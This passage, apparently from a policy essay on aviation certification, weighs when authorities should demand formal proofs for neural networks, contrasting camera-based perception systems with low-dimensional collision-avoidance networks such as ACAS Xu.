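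A general requirement for proofs would lead developers of camera-based systems to prove local robustness to tiny pixel changes, because nobody can specify the property that matters. This would add cost and might give officials false confidence. Evidence from real flights and a verified monitor that does not depend on the camera are more useful for these systems.

The case for requiring proof is much stronger when a network's inputs are a few measured numbers and a failure could be catastrophic. Engineers can specify such inputs exactly, and current verifiers can prove or disprove most ACAS Xu properties in seconds. An authority could reasonably ask for proof that the network's outputs stay within set limits, and for either a closed-loop safety proof or a verified backup. Developers who cannot supply these could still use the network in a less critical function.
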